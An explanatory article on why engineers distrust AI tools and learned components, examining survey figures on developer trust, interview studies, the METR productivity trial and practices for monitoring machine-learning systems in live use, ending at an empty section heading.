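# Engineers' distrust of the AI systems they build and use, and what it means for safety-critical adoption

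## What does it mean for an engineer not to trust an AI system?

Engineers use AI to draft code and documents, and they build it into products such as driver-assistance systems and software that reads medical scans. Many of them, including some who build AI systems for a living, say they do not fully trust it. This distrust matters most in fields where a wrong output can injure someone, because hospitals, regulators and manufacturers there must decide whether to depend on a technology that some of its own makers doubt. But they can learn rather little from the fact that engineers say this, because a person can use a system all day without trusting it.

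*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) examines how experienced programmers work with coding agents, which are AI tools that write, change and test code across a whole project. One developer in the study uses AI assistance for everything but always reads the output and would "never let the agent be completely autonomous". The study deliberately sought likely enthusiasts by contacting people active in AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so this caution is not limited to sceptics. Another respondent described reviewing the code as a duty, because the developer is responsible for it.

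The position is consistent because the developer depends on the agent for speed but reads its output themselves to check that it is correct. As long as they catch the agent's mistakes, each one only takes some time to fix. If the agent worked alone, the same mistakes would go straight into the product.

Chip designers work in much the same way. For *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) interviewed hardware and software engineers who used AI tools heavily at a large chip maker. These engineers asked for small functions and tested each one, and a typical remark was "I still maintain control of the overall project". Several had opinions about the tools' accuracy, but none treated inaccuracy as a reason to stop using them. Moss and colleagues explain this by the checks that already surround any piece of a chip design, which take up more than half of the development effort.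 Accuracy comes from the whole process, including these checks, so the tool's output only has to be good enough for the checks to work on. The study selected heavy users, so it doesn't cover engineers who had tried the tools and given up.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other.

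Willingness carries no risk until someone acts on it, and in this model people act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. A developer whose opinion of a tool stays the same can therefore let it write a throwaway demonstration without reading the code, but refuse to let it work on the code that controls a brake, because the stakes are higher.

Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from cooperation. In their example, an employee works smoothly with a colleague they do not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. A test suite similarly makes an engineer less vulnerable, and so less in need of trust. On their account, monitoring is a sign that someone is *not* taking the risk, which fits the developer who reads every line.

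A definition of trust made for people may not apply to machines. Mayer and colleagues limited theirs to parties that seem to act with a will of their own, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that philosophers still disagree about whether AI can be trusted in this sense. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, while others have adapted theories of trust to fit AI. Lee and See, two engineering researchers, allowed the trusted agent to be either a person or a machine in their review *Trust in automation* (2004). The dispute probably matters less for safety decisions than it seems to, because people who depend on an automatic brake stand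 to lose the same thing whether or not their reliance counts as trust.

For engineering purposes, trust is the willingness to depend on a system when a wrong result would do harm. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that dependence, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Reliance is acting on the system's output, with or without trusting it.

Trust in a system often doesn't match reliance on it. Lee and See point out that operators who trust a machine may still not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Programmers may also rely on an AI tool without much trust in it, for example by accepting its suggestions under time pressure. Yet Baltes and colleagues found that research on programming assistants often treats acceptance of suggestions as a measure of trust, including in work by employees of companies that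 sell such tools. Usage figures are evidence of reliance, but they aren't enough on their own to establish that engineers trust the tools.

### When doubt is accurate

Lee and See use the word *calibration* for the match between a person's trust in a system and how reliably the system can do the task in question. People can trust a system too much or too little, and Lee and See's review has cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefit.

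In this literature, "distrust" means trust that falls short of the system's real capability, so it is a mistake by definition. The word is broader in ordinary speech, and an engineer who says "I don't trust it" may not be making a mistake. If the tool produces errors that look correct, a developer who reads every line is well calibrated, and more trust would let more errors through. But too little trust is also a concern in safety-critical work, where *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) treats unwarranted rejection of AI tools as a risk alongside over-reliance on them.

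Calibration also has to be specific to a task. Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" must be followed by "trust them to do what?", since ability at one task may not carry over to a dissimilar one. Developers make the same distinction. One of Huang and colleagues' respondents uses agents for almost everything, even single-line changes, while another never trusts them to design a whole system. Lee and See add that trust should also adjust to changes over time. This is difficult with AI products, because a supplier can replace the model without changing the product's name, leaving users with trust based on the previous model.

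Baltes and colleagues also take from philosophy the condition that trust be *justified*, meaning that it rests on good evidence. Philosophers distinguish this from calibration, the match between a person's trust and the system's reliability. Trust can be calibrated by luck, with no evidence behind it, or rest on good evidence and still be miscalibrated, for instance when somebody has forged the performance reports. Trust that is calibrated by luck may be enough for a private user, but an engineer who has to sign off a braking system needs justified trust, because other people need to be able to inspect the grounds for the decision.

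### How learned software differs from written software

Those grounds are harder to supply for AI than for ordinary software because the two are made differently. To control when a car brakes, for example, a programmer traditionally writes a rule that applies the brakes if the distance to the object ahead falls below a certain value for the current speed. A second engineer can read that rule and check it against the requirement behind it.

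Now suppose the car must first decide whether the object in its camera image is a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write a good rule for that in terms of pixels. Instead, developers collect many images, have people label them, and run a procedure that gradually adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until its outputs match most of the labels. The result is a machine-learning component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from written rules.

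*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this affects the usual methods of safety engineering. The first thing lost is the specification. A reviewer can check a hand-written program against a document that states what it should do. For a pedestrian detector, examples have to replace most of that document, and examples can mislead. If most of the people in the training images happened to be on zebra crossings, the detector might learn to respond partly to the stripes. It would still score well on similar images, and its code would contain no errors.

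The mathematics makes the gap plain. Write *h* for the model, *x* for an input and *y* for the correct answer. The quantity that everyone cares about is the true error,

R(h) = Pr( h(x) ≠ y ),

the probability of a wrong answer on a case drawn from the whole population of cases that the model will meet. Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has the whole population. Developers fit the model to one sample and then estimate R(h) by the share of wrong answers on a second sample that they kept aside. That share is typically above zero. In written software a known error is a defect that somebody should fix, whereas a learned component normally goes into use with an error rate that its builders expect to remain.

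Learned models are also hard to inspect. Their builders can read every number in a model and test it on any input they like, but they cannot read the numbers as they would read a program to predict how the model will treat a kind of input that nobody has tried. Mohseni and colleagues attribute this to the number of variables, which makes design review unworkable. The problem is usually called opacity, the inability of people, including builders, to say why a system produced a given output. Opacity is different from secrecy, because a model remains opaque even after a company publishes it.

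Large conventional programs, like machine-learning models, are too complex for any one person to hold in mind, and they fail in ways that surprise their authors. But somebody wrote each line of a conventional program for a reason, and a reviewer can in principle trace the line back to that reason. Safety standards rely heavily on this kind of tracing. Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis of automotive software safety in which about 40% of the methods did not apply to machine-learning models. They also describe techniques for looking inside a model, including one that showed that a network trained to steer a car was responding to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. At the time of their survey, designers used such techniques mainly to improve their networks and seldom to support a safety assessment. Research on how models work internally has since advanced, and engineers disagree about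 how much of a system's inner workings they need to understand before they rely on it.

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage, such as the software that steers an automated car. Its operational domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather. Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build or test a system and the data it meets in use. A pedestrian detector built on summer pictures undergoes a shift on the first day of snow. The population behind R(h) has then changed, so the old estimate no longer describes the conditions the car is driving in. A shift can also happen inside the operational domain, as when electric scooters appear on streets where the system is already approved. Opacity makes this harder to deal with, because an engineer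 can't work out what the system will do with a scooter by reading it, as they could with a written rule.

### Whose doubt, and about what

The word "engineers" covers people who build, adapt, and use AI systems. All three groups were involved with a single tool at the chip maker that Moss and colleagues studied. An outside vendor had trained a general-purpose model. A team inside the company had adapted it with standing instructions and, in some versions, a connection to the company's own documents. Design engineers then used the result to write functions and look up error messages. Only the design engineers gave interviews as users of the tool. They complained of answers too generic to help, misread tables, and confusion over the company's own terms, but they were not in a position to explain why the model behaved as it did.

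It therefore matters who is speaking. People who train models have full access to them, so when they say that nobody can explain the models, they are describing opacity. A user who says the same thing may mean only that the vendor has not told them. People who build products around a model fall between the two. They may have little control over how it was made, but they know its intended use and choose the checks around it. Users do not automatically share their confidence. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant for safety-critical car software at AUMOVIO. Its makers gave it one function for writing code and another for checking it. Developers in the pilot used the checking function most, and also ran it on their own existing code. They did not fully trust the assistant's output despite its scores.

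The AUMOVIO assistant also belongs to the easier of the two cases, because a person can inspect the code it writes before that code goes into a car. Even so, the senior engineers in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026), who work on software inside physical devices, treat predictable behaviour and a traceable origin for every piece of code as non-negotiable. A pedestrian detector is the harder case. Programmers can be comfortable using a tool they doubt because they check its output first, but a detector acts on the road within a fraction of a second, before anyone can check.

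Speakers also differ in what they doubt. Some may doubt a single output, such as a function or a reading of a scan. Checking the output can settle that doubt, even without a close reading. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues that the skill is in verifying a change with confidence, and that reading every line was never the most effective way to do it. Agents are somewhat harder to check because they also take actions, such as deleting a file, that may leave no trace in the code they hand over. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions as separate checks.

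An engineer may also doubt a system in a given use, and no single output can settle that doubt. A detector that finds the pedestrian in one image may still miss too many pedestrians over a year of driving. The relevant evidence is a record of the system's performance across many cases from the operational domain, or an argument about its design that reduces the need for such a record.

An engineer may also distrust the company behind the system. Mayer and colleagues held that people judge one another on ability, integrity and benevolence, meaning goodwill towards the person who trusts. Integrity and benevolence are odd qualities to look for in software, but they apply naturally to a supplier. An engineer may doubt that the supplier will report the failures it knows about, or warn customers before it changes the model. The chip maker's tools ran in protected areas of the vendors' servers so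 that confidential designs could not leak to the companies that supplied the models. That precaution would still have had a purpose however accurate the model became. Baltes and colleagues cite an argument that trust in an AI assistant needs evidence about its developer's practices and about outside oversight, as well as evidence about how the assistant works.

Evidence that answers one of these doubts may not resolve the others. An honest supplier can sell a detector that fails in snow, and an engineer can accept one carefully checked output from a system they would never leave to run alone. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) applies this to safety-critical work by assessing each unit of work separately, rather than whether AI is trustworthy in general. For each unit, the framework covers how the AI takes part, what assurance that requires, and what happens when the evidence falls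 short. If it does fall short, the framework calls for rejection, a fallback declared beforehand, or a decision by someone with the authority to make it, so that no output is accepted merely because nobody objected.

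## What do surveys of engineers find?

Most published figures on engineers' trust in AI come from surveys that asked software developers about tools that help them write code. Headline results differ widely. Two surveys published in 2026 led to claims that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-written code and that 87% have some trust in AI output. Both claims can be true of the same people, because the figures depend heavily on how the question is worded and which answers the publisher adds together.

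### Stack Overflow's 2026 survey

The largest of these surveys is the annual one by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. It collected them between 23 June and 5 August and recruited through its website, blog and mailing list, according to *Developers*, an account of the results by the Lebanese news site Libnanews. Anyone could take part, and the open call, *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (Stack Overflow, 2026), encouraged readers to share the survey on any platform.

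In total, 14,304 people, fewer than half of those who took the survey, answered a question about how much they trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow. Each chose one of six answers.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
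| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow added up the four answers that begin "I trust it" and reported that 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* described the same survey as showing growing distrust and little willingness to let AI make important decisions. The table covers a single year, so it can't show whether distrust is growing, but it does show that most people attached a condition to their trust.

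The most popular condition is odd because a developer who can easily verify an output risks little by using it. Many of the 48% are therefore probably describing reliance rather than trust. If so, the 87% is a better measure of how many developers have found a way to use AI than of how many would depend on it.

The answers also overlap, and respondents had to pick one. Someone who trusts AI for low-risk tasks, and only when the output is easy to verify, would agree with two of them, so the 48% probably understates how many developers want to be able to check. The 6.6% may also understate how many use AI for important decisions, because a developer who does so but verifies everything might well have chosen the answer about verification. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counts as an important decision, which may range from choosing a database to releasing software that controls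 a machine.

How people use the tools fits the conditional answers quite well. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on. A developer can spot a mistake in familiar code before anyone runs it, but a mistake on a live system may cause damage before anyone notices it.

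### Why the 2025 figures do not show a collapse or a recovery

A year earlier, Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) found that 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. Trust appears to have collapsed if the 33% is compared with the 6.6%, and to have soared if it is compared with the 87%. Stack Overflow made the second comparison and described the 87% as a huge increase.

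Neither comparison is valid, because the question changed. The older version, which Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) gives in full, began "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools". Respondents answered on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". The 2026 version dropped the word "accuracy", added agents, and replaced the scale with a list of circumstances in which a person might trust the output.

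Suppose a developer thinks AI code is usually right but reads all of it anyway. She would have answered "somewhat trust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026. Her colleague thinks AI code is often wrong but still useful, because he can test it in a minute. He would have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and given the same answer as her in 2026. Neither has changed their mind, but he has moved from the distrusting group into the 87%, and she has moved from the trusting group to outside the 6.6%.

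Stack Overflow's own figures for earlier years are inconsistent. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) put trust in 2025 at 29%, down from 40%, but the results page gives 33%. The company gave no base for the 29%. Most likely, somebody counted only the answer "somewhat trust", which 40.3% chose in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025, and dropped the decimals. The 33% also includes the 3.1% who "highly trust" the tools, so it is the better figure to quote. The 2026 results page gives trust in 2025 as 31%, which matches neither number. This may be a slip, since 31% is the share that Stack Overflow reported as *distrusting* AI accuracy in 2024.

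At least the 2024 and 2025 surveys seem to have used the same scale:

| Answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Somewhat trust | 40.3% | 29.6% |
| Neither | 26.6% | 21.6% (the remainder) |
| Somewhat distrust | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Highly distrust | 7.9% | 19.6% |

The two columns may describe different groups of people, so the fall in trust, which Stack Overflow (2025) announced under a headline about an all-time low, may not be as large as it looks. Of the 60,907 respondents who said whether they used AI tools in 2024, 61.8% did, or about 37,600 people. That year, 37,302 people answered the trust question, so Stack Overflow seems to have put it only to people who already used the tools.

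In 2025 the survey probably put the trust question to non-users as well. They certainly received other AI questions that year, since 23.5% of respondents to a question about frustrations chose "I don't use AI tools regularly". If they also answered the trust question, some of the new distrust came from people the survey had not asked in earlier years.

About 21.5% of the 2025 respondents did not use AI tools. In the extreme case where all of them expressed distrust, trust among users would be 32.7 / 78.5, or about 42%, and distrust would be (45.7 − 21.5) / 78.5, or about 31%. The 2024 figures were 43% and 30%, so almost the whole change would disappear. This assumption is too strong, because some non-users were planning to start and others may have had no opinion. Opinion among users probably did sour somewhat, but the widely reported fall in trust is weaker evidence of that than it looks.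 Stack Overflow publishes the individual answers, so anyone can use them to settle the question.

Stack Overflow's question about how favourable people feel towards AI tools gives a better view of the latest year, because the wording of its answers changed only slightly. About 60% were favourable in 2025 and 62% in 2026, and the share who were "very favourable" rose from 22.9% to 31.6%. This measures liking, which can rise simply because a tool has become more useful. But it would be strange for developers to like AI tools more in a year when their trust in them fell by four-fifths.

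### Other surveys, other thresholds

In January 2026, Sonar, which sells software for checking code quality, published the most negative of the headline figures. It surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the previous year. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese trade-press report, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct. Only 48% said they always verified such code before committing it (adding it to the project's shared record).

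The 96% who don't fully trust AI code include people who think it is nearly always right as well as people who think it is rubbish. An experienced developer might not fully trust a colleague's code, or their own. Another result from the same survey is more informative because it describes how the tools fail. Sixty-one percent agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, which explains why a quick glance at the output may not be enough. This resembles the top complaint in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, in which 66% were frustrated by AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite".

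The same developers were using AI where errors matter. @IT reports that 88% used it for prototypes, 73% for applications that customers use and 58% for mission-critical services, which the business cannot run without. These figures are consistent with the low figure for production work in Stack Overflow's survey, because writing code for an important service is different from operating it. Code normally goes through a review, a set of tests and a staged release before it is fully in operation.

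Sonar's two best-known figures, on trust and checking, do not establish that half of developers ship code they don't trust without checking it. The 48% covers only developers who say they always check, so it would exclude someone who skips the check on a throwaway prototype but never on customer software. Determining whether unchecked code reaches mission-critical services would require data on how often the same developers skip checks there, which separate percentages for trust, checking and use cannot provide.

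Smaller surveys have covered specialised groups. Solidity is a programming language for contracts that run automatically on a blockchain and often control money. In the Solidity project's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents used AI tools at least monthly and 45% said they distrusted the output. That level of distrust is almost the same as Stack Overflow's 46% for that year, even though a mistake in such a contract can be very expensive. The online calculator website Omni Calculator surveyed 403 engineers and students in the United States and found that 6% trusted AI results without hesitation. Data-centre operators' answers to an Uptime Institute survey varied by task, as did those of the developers in Huang and colleagues' study.

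One result clearly points the other way. Temporal, which makes software that companies use to run long automated processes, including AI agents, reported that 85.5% of its respondents trusted agents' outputs at least somewhat. That is far higher than 33%, even though agents are supposed to be harder to trust. Perhaps people who already run agents have had good experiences with them, or those with bad experiences stopped using them. The threshold matters here too, since "at least somewhat" includes nearly everyone who doesn't distrust the outputs outright.

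Few respondents report unconditional trust in AI in any survey that has asked about it. The share was 3.1% for "highly trust" in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about 4% for full trust in Sonar's, 6% in Omni Calculator's, and 6.6% for important decisions in Stack Overflow's latest. The surveys put different questions to different samples, so the small differences between these figures are not meaningful, but the consistent single-digit share is the most robust finding in this literature. The share with "some" trust ranges from a third to nearly nine-tenths, mostly because the surveys offered different answer options.

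### How much error is there in these numbers?

Reports on surveys often quote a margin of error, which covers the luck of the draw in a random sample. For a share *p* among *n* people, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Take the 6.6% who trust AI for important decisions:

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 14,304) ≈ 0.0021

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 0.4 percentage points, so the true figure would lie between roughly 6.2% and 7.0%. The same calculation gives a margin of about 2.3 points for Omni Calculator's figure of 6%, which came from 403 people.

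This precision is an illusion, because the formula assumes that chance alone decided who answered. In the Stack Overflow survey, respondents decided. Even among those who began it, more than half gave no answer on trust. The number of answers drops from 21,115 on the size of people's employers to 14,304 on trust, which suggests that many people simply got tired of a survey with 103 questions. If *m* is the share of people who gave no answer, the error this causes is

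m × (p_answered − p_silent),

where the two values of *p* are the rates among those who answered and those who didn't. Here *m* is about 0.54. Suppose that the silent group trusted AI with important decisions twice as often, at 13.2%. The figure for all 30,903 people would then be about 10%, a shift more than eight times as large as the margin of error. Nobody knows whether the silent group differs that much, or in which direction, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not help to find out.

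Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to come across the survey. This could easily bias the answers on trust in particular, because AI tools compete with the site. In the 2026 results, 64% of respondents said they visited it less for simple questions. Developers who have moved entirely to AI would have little reason to visit, so the survey may well under-represent the people who trust AI most.

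The pool has also shrunk quickly, from about 65,000 responses in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 31,000 in 2026, so some of any change between years could come from who stopped responding. Analysts cannot correct for this by limiting the sample to professionals in the same way each year. Our World in Data notes that the 2026 survey no longer asked whether respondents were developers by profession, so its chart instead uses people who create code as a primary part of their job.

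The level of trust a survey finds can depend on which countries its respondents come from. Among the ten countries with the most respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, trust in AI tools ranged from 22% in Germany to 56% in India, a gap far larger than any sampling error. A survey that reached more Indian and fewer German developers would show higher trust even if no developer had changed their mind.

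Sonar's recruitment raises similar doubts. In *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Sonar thanked its user community for supplying many of the responses. Members of a forum about code-checking software are likely to care more about checking code than most developers do.

Almost every sponsor also has a commercial interest in the results. Sonar's survey found a gap between distrust and verification, and Sonar sells a product that addresses it. Stack Overflow licenses its archive of human-written answers as a way to make AI more trustworthy, and when it published the 2025 results, its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, argued for AI built on "curated knowledge bases". Omni Calculator offers an alternative to asking a chatbot to do arithmetic. Temporal sells to companies that want to run agents, and its survey produced the encouraging result. Sponsors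 can influence what a survey appears to show by choosing the questions, thresholds and headline result, though nothing here suggests that any of them invented data.

Headlines about surveys can misstate what was asked. In 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers why they would still want to ask another person for help if AI could do most coding tasks in the future. Three-quarters chose the answer about not trusting AI's answers. Stack Overflow described this correctly in one place, as something people would do *when* they don't trust an answer, but wrote in its press release that "Three quarters (75.3%) of users said they don't trust AI answers". That presents a reason for seeking help in an imagined future as a judgment of present tools. When Stack Overflow asked developers directly that year, 46% said they distrusted AI tools.

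The respondents' answers about coding tools are also weak evidence of whether engineers would accept a learned component that acts by itself in a safety-critical setting such as a car or a hospital. In 2025, 27% of respondents were full-stack developers, who build both the visible and the hidden parts of web applications, and 11% were students.

### What lies behind the percentages

Interviews don't measure how common a view is, but they help explain why 48% of people chose an answer about verification and so few chose the one about important decisions. The chip designers in Moss and colleagues' study and the developers in Huang and colleagues' had built their work around checking, so whether they trusted the tool seldom came up. When a survey asks engineers like these about trust, they make their answer conditional on checking because that is how they already work.

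A company can also delegate heavily to agents while keeping the final decision with people, roughly as the survey answers would suggest. In an August 2026 technical note described by Libnanews, Uber said that it assigns more than 70% of its requests for code changes to agents. Engineers still approve the work or take it over at some points in the process. The figure is Uber's own, and it doesn't mean that agents do 70% of the engineering, because a request can be anything from a one-line fix to a large rewrite.

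Many developers say that checking AI output adds to their work. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, collected 28,945 responses for its 2026 survey of developers. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news report, 58% said they had to spend more time reviewing AI-generated code or other material, and 42% said they had to spend more time correcting or rewriting it. In Sonar's survey, 38% said AI-written code took more work to review than code written by people. Some of what surveys record as distrust may therefore be a complaint about the extra work, since a developer can believe that a tool is accurate enough to be worth using and still resent having to check its output every time.

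People who use AI more often also report less distrust. In a smaller survey in early 2026, Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), lack of trust in the results was the main barrier to learning with AI for 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. Daily users may have learned where the tools are reliable, or people who trusted the tools from the start may have become daily users. A single survey can't separate these explanations, and only the first gives a manager reason to expect that more use will reduce the doubts of sceptical staff.

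Surveys give only limited support to the common claim that experience makes developers warier of AI. Stack Overflow called experienced developers the most cautious group in 2025, but 20% of them highly distrusted AI accuracy, against 19.6% of all respondents, and 2.6% highly trusted it, against 3.1%. JetBrains found a wider gap when it asked developers to compare AI solutions with their own. Among those with one or two years' experience, 60% thought the AI solutions were slightly or clearly better, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. But a senior engineer and a beginner could have the same opinion of the tool and still answer this question differently, because the senior engineer writes better code.

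### Do developers judge the tools correctly?

All these surveys record what people say about tools they use every day. A 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, casts doubt on whether daily users know how well the tools work for them. The trial measured speed rather than trust, so people's impressions could be compared with timed results.

Libnanews reports on a METR study in which 16 experienced developers worked through 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The tasks were on large open-source projects they had known for five years on average, and METR allowed AI on some tasks but not others. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with the Claude models of the time. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them faster.

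These people were experts on their own projects and had just done the tasks, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. That should lower confidence in survey answers about productivity. In the JetBrains survey, for example, 76% of regular AI users said they code faster, which may be true, but their answers are poor evidence for it.

The trial's implications for answers about trust are less clear. People can hardly be mistaken about whether they feel willing to depend on a tool, at least not in the way they can be mistaken about how much time it saves. But whether that willingness is well calibrated depends on how often the tool is wrong, and someone who misjudges time saved could also misjudge error rates, in either direction. A developer may remember the bug that took all afternoon to find and forget forty suggestions that worked, or never learn about the errors that slipped through.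 Statements about behaviour also deserve some suspicion. The 48% in Sonar's survey who say they always verify AI code are reporting a habit their profession approves of, and the survey could not measure whether they do it.

The slowdown can't be generalized to all AI coding, because the study had only sixteen participants and they worked on familiar codebases, where experts have the least to gain from help. Three earlier experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found that access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, raised the number of tasks completed each week by about 26% among those who used it. Those experiments counted finished tasks in ordinary company work, so the two results don't contradict each other. The tools have also changed a great deal since early 2025.

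In February 2026, METR reported that a new experiment, meant to update its earlier result, was giving an unreliable signal. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Others withheld tasks that they might have had to do without it, and working time was hard to record when developers ran several agents at once. The new estimates suggested a speed-up, but their margins of uncertainty included no effect. METR thought it plausible that AI had become more helpful since its first trial but could not tell by how much. Self-selection affected the experiment, much as it affects the surveys, and had probably removed the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. The refusals also show that some developers had come to rely on AI so heavily that they would not give it up even for part of a study, whatever they might have told a survey about trusting it.

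## What do the builders of AI systems doubt, and has their doubt stopped a release?

The developers in these surveys were mostly judging tools made by others. People who put a machine-learning component into their own product have a harder task, because they must decide before release whether it will behave acceptably when customers use it. An interview study by Shankar and colleagues takes its title from an engineer who told them "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production", where "production" means live use.

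*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) summarises Shankar and colleagues' interviews with 18 machine-learning engineers. The engineers described running a model in live use as repetitive, manual teamwork. They had trouble tracking the quality of incoming data and working out which alerts mattered. When something broke, they had to search a long chain of models and data-processing steps for the cause, and rare errors were particularly hard to debug.

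The engineer's remark can apply even to models that had been tested, because a test covers only cases the team already has, and users bring new ones. The interviews date from 2022, before most of today's products built on language models, but later studies of builders report much the same difficulty.

### What goes wrong after release

Naveed and colleagues surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine-learning systems, and 70% had encountered problems in live use. The largest group of problems, 38%, concerned the quality of the model's output. The causes respondents blamed included *data drift*, a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, and *concept drift*, where the right answer changes even though the inputs may look the same. For example, when criminals learn to imitate ordinary purchases, a pattern that a fraud detector could once treat as innocent can now indicate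 fraud.

Many of the other problems had little to do with machine learning. Slow responses made up 25% and infrastructure problems 14%, including recommendation engines that crash under Black Friday traffic. Together these are about as common as problems with output quality, and conventional websites have them too. So an engineer who says a system surprised them in live use may mean that a server was overloaded.

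Products built on another company's language model can also fail in ways their builders can't fix. One respondent blamed poor answers on the outside services that connected the product to its model, saying they could be unreliable once the product was live. Another complained that the model did not properly follow the instructions in the prompt. Engineers can reword the prompt or change suppliers, but they can't correct the model itself.

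What most builders do about all this is watch the system while it runs. The obvious thing to watch is the error rate, but that requires the correct answer for each live case, and the correct answer often arrives late or not at all. Teams therefore also watch the inputs. One method that respondents reported is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the old and new values of a single measurement, such as the brightness of an image. Let F_train(x) be the share of training images with brightness at or below *x*, and F_live(x) the same share among recent live images. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

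D = max over x of | F_train(x) − F_live(x) |

If 20% of the training images were darker than a certain level and 55% of December's images are, D is at least 0.35, and a monitor would probably raise an alert. The alert shows that the images have become darker, but not whether the model now misses more pedestrians. The monitor would not raise an alert in a pure case of concept drift, where the inputs have not changed.

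Thresholds are hard to set too. Suppose a team tracks 20 such measurements, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a given day. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Engineers who get a false alarm on most days learn to ignore alarms, and respondents did complain of alert fatigue. The team could loosen the thresholds, but then it would take longer to detect real changes.

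Not everyone monitors. Naveed and colleagues compared who did with who had met problems:

| | Had met problems in live use | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors live systems | 58% | 19% |
| Does not monitor | 10% | 11% |

These shares add up to 98%, presumably because of rounding or missing answers. About three-quarters of those who monitor had run into problems, compared with about half of those who don't. Monitoring is very unlikely to cause problems, so either it reveals problems that other teams miss, or teams start monitoring after something goes wrong. The survey doesn't show which. If the first explanation is even partly right, some of the 11% have had problems without knowing it, and they trust their systems because they haven't looked for problems.

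The 77% figure may also overstate how common monitoring is in the field. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, by Zimelewicz and colleagues, found that most models in live use were not monitored. Both findings could be right, because the 77% counts people, while the earlier survey counts models. Someone who monitors one important model but neglects four minor ones would count towards the 77%, but would add four unmonitored models to the earlier survey's count. People who agree to answer a questionnaire about monitoring are probably also keener on it than their colleagues.

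Detecting and fixing a problem took one or two days for 44% of respondents and at least three days, sometimes more than a week, for about 40%. Such a delay may be tolerable for a shop's recommendations, but it would not be for a pedestrian detector unless the car had some other protection in the meantime. These figures don't measure how long customers were exposed to bad output, because a team can sometimes return to an earlier version within minutes and look for the cause afterwards.

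Few of the people in this survey build safety-critical systems. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, and they had most often worked in education. Naveed and colleagues mention a study based on ten interviews about safety-critical systems. Its participants had many of the same complaints, but also said that it was unclear what a monitor should check at runtime and that safety standards offered little technical guidance on how to monitor a learned component.

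The builders also seem to want warnings and repairs more than explanations. When asked how monitoring tools should improve, they chose easier set-up most often (19% of all choices), followed by better monitoring of performance (18%). Explanations of problems and their causes came last, at 7%. That may only reflect what people expect from a monitoring tool, since an engineer could think it very important to understand a model and still see no point in a dashboard that explains it.

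### Doubts about a model that somebody else trained

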